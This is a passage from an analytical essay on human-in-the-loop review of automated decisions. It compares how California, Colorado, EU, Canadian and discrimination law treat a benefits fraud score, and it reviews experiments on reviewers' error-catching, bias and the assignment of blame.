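California's privacy agency, the CPPA, first proposed a broader rule. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (October 2024) covered technology that makes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. The last category included any tool whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision, so it would have covered a score that a loan officer relied on.

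CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the agency was going beyond its powers, and argued that people's right to opt out must be limited to significant decisions made without human involvement. The agency revised the draft in May 2025. The final rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The agency defined that phrase as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement", so the test is again whether a person took part, even though "substantially" suggests a matter of degree.

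According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, California's rules require the human reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who is free to overrule a score but never opens the application fails the second requirement, so the rules apply to the lender.

From 1 January 2027, covered businesses must tell people about the technology before using it on them. With some exceptions, they must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and don't cover public benefits. The rules therefore wouldn't help the claimant even if the agency dismissed the caseworker and let the software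 stop payments alone.

The CPPA also removed references to artificial intelligence to make the rules simpler to implement, though it says the rules can still apply to AI. The narrower definition matters more because, according to the National Law Review, an organisation can avoid "burdensome compliance activities" if enough human involvement remains.

### When a score influences the outcome in Colorado

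Colorado's law can still apply when a person reviews the algorithm's output. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a 2024 AI act that had never taken effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delayed it. Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date on 20 November.

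The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers a tool if its output "materially influences" an important decision about someone's job, home, loan, education or public benefits, among other things. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The bill doesn't cover incidental or clerical uses.

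In Colorado, an organisation that uses the tool must say so. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what was decided and what part the tool played. The affected person can then ask to correct wrong data about them, though not the score itself, and to have a human reviewer reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and must not "default to the system output". In California, by contrast, having a human reviewer can exempt a tool from the rules.

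Enforcement is weaker. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a breach before he acts. A person who never receives an explanation can't sue for one under this law.

The hardest part is establishing whether a score affected the outcome, since the caseworker herself may not know. The legislature told the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reports that his department asked the public to comment on two possible standards. An interim draft of 6 October proposed a presumption that an output about a person had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at the output and the decision was "consistent with" it. The organisation could rebut this with evidence from the time, such as a record that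 the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It applies equally to a trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion on independent grounds and to one who never looked at the file. Crenshaw also thinks it removes an incentive to pay for human review.

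Suppose the software flags 100 claimants and the caseworker stops payments to 80 of them. Without the score she would have stopped 60 of those 80 anyway, so the score changed the outcome for 20 people. The presumption covers all 80. Crenshaw is right about the 60, but the presumption does limited harm in their cases, because the agency only has to send a letter that overstates the score's importance and perhaps look at the case again. It can avoid both if its records show a real review. Without the presumption, somebody would have to identify the other 20, and only the agency has the files needed to do that.

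The same presumption would be harder to defend if the law banned the tools it covers, because a mistake about a tool's influence would then make the agency give up the tool rather than send a letter.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had already complained in its *Colorado ADMT Comments* that the law could reach a very broad range of ordinary business activity. EPIC and two other advocacy groups argued at the October hearing stage that the rules should be stronger. The Colorado attorney general's page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, says he would consider comments received by 26 October in drafting the final rules.

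Much of this may not apply to the benefits claimant. The law lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but it excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention. Its duties also fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not describe a state agency. Stopping someone's benefits is arguably a decision about her eligibility, even if the agency calls its software fraud prevention. But if the exclusion applies, the law imposes fewer duties for a tool used to accuse people of fraud than for one used to check whether they earn too much, although the accusation is surely more serious.

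### Advice to officials in the EU and Canada

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including its use by public authorities to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Article 6 exempts a listed tool that poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Software that only sorts incoming documents might be exempt, but a tool that profiles people cannot be. A fraud score profiles people, so it is high-risk however carefully the caseworker reads the file, as long as the software counts as AI. A fixed rule that a programmer wrote by hand may not count as AI.

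Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The agency must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also tell claimants that it uses the system and, if a decision significantly affects someone, explain on request what part the system played. The caseworker's involvement doesn't release the agency from any of these duties, several of which are meant to make her involvement effective.

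These duties were due to apply to such systems from August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, is broader still. It defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". If the benefit were federal, such as employment insurance, the fraud score would be covered. Before using it, the department would have to complete and publish an assessment rating the system's likely impact from one to four. It would also have to tell claimants about the system, explain decisions to them and let them challenge the results.

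The Canadian rating also determines whether a person must make the final decision. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but not at the two higher ones, where the stakes are greater. Having a person decide doesn't exempt the department from the directive's other duties. The directive's weakness is that it is a government policy instead of a statute, so the government largely enforces it against itself.

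### Why a recruiter doesn't cure a biased ranking

Discrimination law is older than any of these rules and applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many of the risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. He describes a British medical school that wrote a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, modelled on the school's past admissions decisions. The program disadvantaged women and people from immigrant families because the staff who made those earlier decisions had done the same.

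The leading American case about such software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none. He sued Workday, not the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire.

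In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let most of the case continue. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. She warned that drawing an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" could gut the discrimination laws. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

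A human who makes the final choice often can't repair a biased ranking. Suppose software shortlists 10 per cent of younger applicants and 4 per cent of older ones. A fair recruiter then interviews everyone on the shortlist and hires half of each group. The employer hires 5 per cent of the younger applicants and 2 per cent of the older ones, so an older applicant still has only 40 per cent of a younger applicant's chance. The recruiter's fairness doesn't remove this disparity because she never meets the older applicants whom the software left off the shortlist.

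In the UK, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This applies to the fraud score, and Sargeant and colleagues show that it also applies to how the agency presents the score to its caseworkers. For uncertain predictions, they compare hiding the prediction from the reviewer with showing it with a yellow warning flag.

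Suppose an estimated chance of fraud between 32 and 68 per cent counts as uncertain. If the agency has little data about recent immigrants, more of their scores may fall in that range. Hiding those scores then sends more immigrants into a slower process that depends more on the individual caseworker, and this may itself be unlawful discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues consider flagging uncertain scores easier to defend, because everyone goes through the same process and the caseworker still sees the score. But they warn that caseworkers could treat a flag as a reason for suspicion, and nobody yet knows whether flags improve decisions.

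British public authorities must also look for discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken this duty because they hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether their face recognition software was biased. The court didn't require proof that it was. A benefits agency should therefore check whether a fraud score is biased before buying it, even if a caseworker will read every file.

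Discrimination law also has gaps. It protects only certain characteristics, so a score that penalises people who often move house is lawful unless the penalty particularly affects a protected group or another law forbids it. A claimant also needs to know that a score exists and how it treats other people, and the notices that Colorado requires could reveal only that it exists. Under Colorado's new law, using such a tool is no defence to a discrimination claim. Courts must divide the fault between the tool's developer and the organisation that used it, and a contract can't make one of them bear the other's share.

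### The fraud score under each law

| Law | What brings a tool within it | Is the score covered if a caseworker reads it? | Main duties if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, sections 35a and 31a | A fully automatic decision | No | A limit on which decisions may be automatic |
| UK, 2025 Act | "No meaningful human involvement" | Only if she rubber-stamps it | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, a way to contest |
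| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based "solely" on automated processing | Possibly, if she draws strongly on it | Authority in legislation, with safeguards |
| California, from January 2027 | A decision "without human involvement" | No, and public benefits are outside the rules | Notice, and an opt-out or appeal |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Material influence | Doubtful, because of the fraud exclusion | Notice, explanation, correction, human review |
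| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A listed use, unless exempt | Yes, if it is AI | Oversight by trained staff, notice, explanation |
| Canada's directive | A tool that assists or replaces judgment | Yes, in a federal department | Impact assessment, notice, explanation, recourse |
| Discrimination law | Unjustified disadvantage to a protected group | Yes | Avoid or justify the disadvantage |

### What each type of law encourages

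Suppose the agency stops 10,000 people's payments a year. Reviewing each case for ten seconds would take about 28 hours a year, and reviewing each for 20 minutes would take more than 3,300. If any human approval exempted the score from the law, the agency would have a strong reason to choose the ten-second review. Clyde (2021) made this complaint about the GDPR in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, writing that companies "merely need to institute human review departments" to avoid its protections.

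Defenders of these laws can answer that a ten-second approval doesn't count as human review. The UK requires meaningful involvement and California sets out three requirements, so an agency or business that relied on a token reviewer would still be covered by the law and in breach of it. This answer works in principle, but the claimant can't tell a token reviewer from a real one, and the regulator would have to inspect the organisation's records to find out. A presumption like Colorado's would help here too. The law could presume there was no reviewer unless the organisation had a record of what she considered and why she agreed.

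A second defence is that someone who has already had a real human review has less need of a right to one. That is true, but she still needs to know what the decision was based on. In Michigan, even a conscientious caseworker might have taken an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud, and the claimant could have corrected the mistake if she had known what the agency was relying on. The UK Act's rules on automated decisions remove the right to information when there is a real human review, and they should keep it.

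Laws based on influence give organisations less reason to add a token reviewer and more reason to disguise their software's influence. Colorado's law excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. An agency could therefore replace its score with a written summary of each file that opens with the most suspicious payments, and the caseworker might be influenced just as much. But without this exclusion, the law might apply whenever an official used software to shorten a long letter. A regulator could test a doubtful tool by giving caseworkers the same files with and without the summary and comparing their decisions.

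A law that covers all advice avoids arguments about how much a tool influenced a decision, but it can burden tools that hardly matter. A department might have to assess a program that suggests which form a claimant needs, and some officials would give up a useful tool to avoid the paperwork. Canada limits this burden by tying duties to a tool's impact rating, so a minor tool needs little beyond the assessment itself. It also seems wrong to judge a tool trivial because it is simple, since Australia's Robodebt scheme did its damage by dividing annual incomes by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

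Discrimination law encourages organisations to test the results of their decisions, whoever made them, but a private company may prefer not to test if the findings could help someone sue it. British public authorities are less free to avoid testing because failing to investigate can itself be a breach. Discrimination law can also discourage companies from adding a human reviewer to escape the UK's safeguards for automated decisions. Sargeant and colleagues point out that doing so may increase a company's risk under the Equality Act if the reviewer tends to overrule favourable scores for members of a protected group.

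## Experiments on human reviewers: errors caught and blame assigned

Many laws on automated decisions rely on a reviewer to catch a tool's mistakes. But reviewers make mistakes too, so an agency may make more wrong decisions after adding a reviewer.

### When review adds errors

As in the first section, e is the tool's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f her false-alarm rate. If each case has only two possible outcomes, rejecting a wrong output corrects it, and the final error rate is

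e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

The first term counts the tool's errors that she misses, and the second counts the errors she adds. Suppose she catches 30 per cent of the wrong outputs and rejects 2 per cent of the correct ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 cases with tools of different quality.

| Tool's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she catches | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
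|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |

Review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, which is the same as

e > f / (c + f).

This reviewer corrects as many errors as she introduces when the tool's error rate is 6.25 per cent. She is equally skilled in all three rows, but a better tool gives her fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that she might wrongly change. If an agency improves its software, a review that used to reduce errors may therefore start to add them.

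The total gives every error equal weight. Suppose the tool proposes 1,000 speeding fines and 50 of them are wrong. Without review, 50 people are wrongly fined. With review, 35 people are wrongly fined and 19 offenders escape a fine. That is four more errors overall, but review is still preferable if a wrongful fine is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a missed offence.

### Better than people alone, worse than the score

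In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how well people use a tool's advice. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read short profiles of 25 defendants whom American courts had released before trial, and estimated the risk that each would miss court or be arrested again. Green and Chen had records of what happened after each release, so they could check the estimates. Some participants also saw a risk score from a tool about as accurate as those that courts use.

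In the results, a false positive is a defendant who stayed out of trouble despite an estimated risk above 50 per cent. The accuracy of an estimate is 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so a perfect estimate scores 1.

| | People without the score | People with the score | The score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |
| Average accuracy | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |

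People did better with the score than without it, but on average they would have done better still by copying it. This favors human involvement if the alternative is people judging without the score, but counts against it if the alternative is using the score alone.

Participants also had little idea when to trust the score. Their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw. The more confident they were in their own estimates, the worse they tended to do.

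When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it moved their estimates about 26 per cent more strongly for Black defendants than for white defendants. Participants also went above the score in 30 per cent of their estimates for Black defendants, compared with 22 per cent for white defendants. Part of the reason seems to be double counting. Participants tended to raise their estimates because of a defendant's earlier convictions, which the tool had already taken into account, and the Black defendants had more convictions on average.

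These participants were members of the public, and half finished the whole study, including a tutorial and two surveys, within about 12 minutes. A more important limitation is that the profiles contained only the five facts the tool used, plus race and gender. Someone with no other relevant information has little chance of improving on a good statistical model. The Dane County judge, who did better than the tool, could use information the tool didn't have.

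*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) raises the possibility that risk scores also make people focus on reducing risk at the expense of other values. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk on this research, reports that participants who saw the scores became more averse to risk. If so, a score could make an official's decisions worse even if it made her predictions more accurate, because she would give too little weight to the defendant's liberty.

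### Fair and discriminatory advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Spanish university, tested professionals instead. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports their experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

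About a third of the professionals chose without advice. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed both AIs equally, though neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Without advice, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this tendency, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI didn't remove bias by nationality.

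EU Policy Lab (2025), a summary on a European Commission site, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is convincing, but the second is less so, because the experiment compared people who had an AI with people who didn't, not with the AI acting alone. The generic AI strongly favoured men and people often ignored it, so their choices were probably less biased than its recommendations.

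The payment also gave people a reason to accept discriminatory advice, because the generic AI predicted the applicants' performance more accurately than the fair one. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A bank that wants its staff to reject discriminatory advice may therefore have to change what it rewards, because staff who notice the discrimination may still accept the advice.

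A reviewer's prejudices can also affect which advice she accepts. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave Dutch participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

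This selective pattern didn't reappear when the two researchers tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants. The researchers suggest that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. That is plausible, but it remains a guess without a similar test from before the scandal.

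The European study also found little evidence that AI advice strengthens prejudice. The professionals' stated preferences for certain types of applicant affected their choices about equally with and without an AI.

### Too much trust or too little

Lawmakers worry about automation bias, but Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals they studied as averse to algorithms. The same person can have both problems, because a reviewer who can't tell good outputs from bad ones will accept many wrong outputs and reject many correct ones.

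Simply telling a reviewer to be more sceptical may increase the total number of errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. If she catches 30 per cent of those and rejects 2 per cent of the correct ones, she misses 70 errors and adds 18, for a total of 88. If, after a warning about automation bias, she catches 50 per cent but rejects 10 per cent of the correct ones, she misses 50 and adds 90, for a total of 140.

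*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to help where people had outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI had outperformed people. This is to be expected, since a skilled reviewer has most to offer when the tool is poor. These are averages, so an office can't know whether combining them will help until it has tested its own tool and staff.

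Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Scepticism is useful if it makes people check more carefully, but rejecting more suggestions without doing so does harm.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 274 participants watched a delivery drone get into ten emergencies and had seven seconds to choose a response to each. A simulated AI either left all six possible actions available or narrowed them to four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, it never removed the correct action. Participants with one option, and so no real choice, made the most accurate decisions. Those with two options did no better than those with six, although the AI had removed four wrong actions.

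Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Rejecting everything wouldn't have saved the drone, so the low rate isn't good evidence of rubber-stamping. Removing options worked only because the AI was right. If it had sometimes left a single wrong option, participants would have needed a useful way to refuse it.

### What helps reviewers

The best-supported improvement is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the tool's output. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting a risk score, with 1,156 people estimating defendants' risk and 732 estimating whether borrowers would repay their loans. People who made their own estimate before seeing the score, and could then revise it, did best in both settings. Explaining the score, or filling in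 its answer as the default, also led to better results than giving people no score.

Feedback was less successful. Some participants learned the actual outcome of each case after judging it, which few real reviewers do, but they did not reliably outperform people without a score. None of the methods taught people to judge the score's accuracy or removed the racial bias in how they used it. The participants were again members of the public, so the order of steps needs testing with professionals.

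Judging first takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case. It also creates a useful record, since an agency can measure the score's influence as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (score − first estimate).

If a caseworker first estimates a 30 per cent risk, sees a score of 50 and settles on 42, the score's influence is 0.6, because she moved 12 of the 20 points towards it. If she starts at 50 and stays there, she agrees with the score without being influenced by it. An ordinary log would record only her final estimate, so it would not show how much the score influenced her.

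Agencies can also make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. Beck and colleagues found that people who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. This suggests that a reviewer who must write an explanation only when she disagrees will disagree too rarely. Requiring reasons for both answers would remove the imbalance, but the experiment didn't test that. Reviewers might think harder or just paste the same sentence into every file. In the drone experiment, everyone answered questions about their reasoning after each decision, so there was no comparison group without the questions.

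The case for giving reviewers more time rests mainly on common sense. The Cigna doctors' 1.2 seconds a claim was clearly too little, but none of the experiments described here gave some reviewers more time than others, so they can't show whether ten minutes is better than five. Extra time is also of limited use to a reviewer who has only the information the tool used. Being able to phone the claimant may help her more.

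Agencies could also plant errors in a tool's output, much as airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. People tend to miss rare targets more often, so planted errors may keep reviewers alert when the tool seldom makes mistakes. They may also make reviewers suspicious of correct outputs, so an agency should measure false alarms as well as errors caught.

### How many planted errors a test needs

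Planting errors is better established as a way to measure what share of errors reviewers catch than as a way to help them catch more. The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, because a misspelt name is easy to spot and shows little about whether a caseworker would notice that the software had averaged someone's wages. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the agency must also remove it before it affects anyone.

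A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 6 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 50 per cent. If she catches 30 of 100, the range is about 21 to 39 per cent. To measure her false alarms, the agency also needs an independent judgment of the outputs she rejected, and of enough others to be sure which ones were correct.

If she also rejects 20 of 1,000 correct outputs, her false-alarm rate is probably between 1.1 and 2.9 per cent. Combining the extremes of the two ranges puts her break-even point between about 3 and 12 per cent. If the tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time, even this fairly large test can't show whether her review reduces errors. The agency could pool the results of several reviewers, but that would hide the differences between them.

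An agency can also withhold the tool's output at random to test whether it helps reviewers. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes studies that randomise individual decisions from those that randomise decision-makers or whole groups of them. The difference matters because caseworkers who see the score in half of their cases may learn to imitate it in the others, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. The agency could avoid this by giving the score to some caseworkers and not to others, but the study would then need more caseworkers.

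People may also behave differently as they get used to a tool. The Mechanical Turk participants judged 25 or 40 cases each, while a clerk may judge that many in a morning. Judges in Virginia seemed to use their risk scores less over the years, a change that would not show up in an experiment lasting an afternoon.

### Who gets the blame

When a decision turns out badly, people seem willing to blame software. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments with about 200 Americans each, using bail cases based on real defendants from Florida. In the first, either an AI program or an experienced human adviser recommended whether a judge should grant bail. In the second, either the AI or a human judge made the decision. Participants read whether the defendant had reoffended, then rated how much they agreed with statements, for example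 that the adviser should take the blame.

Participants blamed the AI and the human about equally, both as advisers and as decision-makers, and didn't blame either much. They thought the human had more authority, more of the necessary skills and more of a duty to protect people. They wanted both to justify themselves, but expected this slightly less of the AI adviser than of the human adviser. There was no significant difference when the AI made the decision.

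The experiments don't compare the blame given to a judge who follows an AI's advice with the blame given to one who decides alone, which is the comparison that matters most for reviewers. In the first experiment, the judge always followed the advice, but participants rated only the adviser. Lima and colleagues therefore can't show whether following an AI reduces the judge's blame or makes her a moral crumple zone. A further experiment could describe the same bad outcome with and without the advice and ask people to rate the judge.

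The drone experiment asked reviewers how responsible they themselves felt. Every possible action in the final emergency led to a crash, so all participants experienced a failure. Those left with a single option felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had understood less and caused less. Participants with two options felt as responsible as those with six.

The developer's responsibility rating stayed about the same in every group, even when the reviewer's was lower. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. Its summary reports no change, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six. If an agency gives reviewers only an "approve" button, they may therefore feel less responsible for the outcome without anyone holding the system's supplier more responsible.

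### Blame that people assign and blame that people deserve

These surveys show what people believe about responsibility, and those beliefs aren't always justified. Participants in the bail experiments rated whether an AI should compensate victims, but an AI has no assets to pay them with. Most philosophical accounts also hold that an AI can't deserve blame, because it isn't a moral agent. If the public blames the software for a wrongful detention, the people who chose it may not be questioned, even though they could answer.

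A reviewer's sense of responsibility can also be right or wrong. A participant with one option and seven seconds had little influence on the outcome and little chance to understand the situation, so she was probably right to feel less responsible. A doctor who could have opened a patient's file and chose not to may feel no more responsible than that participant, but she is partly to blame for her own ignorance. Her employer shares the blame if it set a target that left no time to open files.

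Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, list five places where human review can fail: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. If a reviewer falls asleep, the failure lies with the person. But if she had too little time to react or a screen she couldn't understand, the failure lies in the workflow or the interface, even though her name is on the decision.

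They also argue that making a decision easier to explain can make it harder to say who is responsible. A caseworker who only approves or rejects a finished result is easy to identify, but may be unable to explain how the software reached it. If she and the software exchange questions and answers throughout the case, each exchange reveals something about the reasoning, but the result comes from many small contributions. An agency could reduce the problem by recording the exchanges and making one official answerable for the result, if that official has the power to change it.

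### Does a human make a decision seem fairer?

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people rated legal proceedings led by a human judge as fairer than those led by an AI. Offering a hearing and giving understandable reasons made the AI's proceedings seem fairer and could offset much of the difference. Some of what people value in a human judge may therefore be the chance to speak and to hear reasons they understand.

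However, the experiment replaced the judge, while most of the laws discussed earlier add a reviewer to a tool. It doesn't show whether a benefits claimant would feel better treated because a caseworker had approved the software's result. Its participants also rated imagined proceedings, and somebody who has just lost her benefits may care more about the result.

Even if a reviewer's signature makes decisions seem fairer, that is a poor reason to add a reviewer who does nothing. A claimant who trusts the signature may decide not to appeal, even though nobody has read her file. If she gets a real hearing, she is at least right that someone considered her case, and she has a chance to correct the facts.
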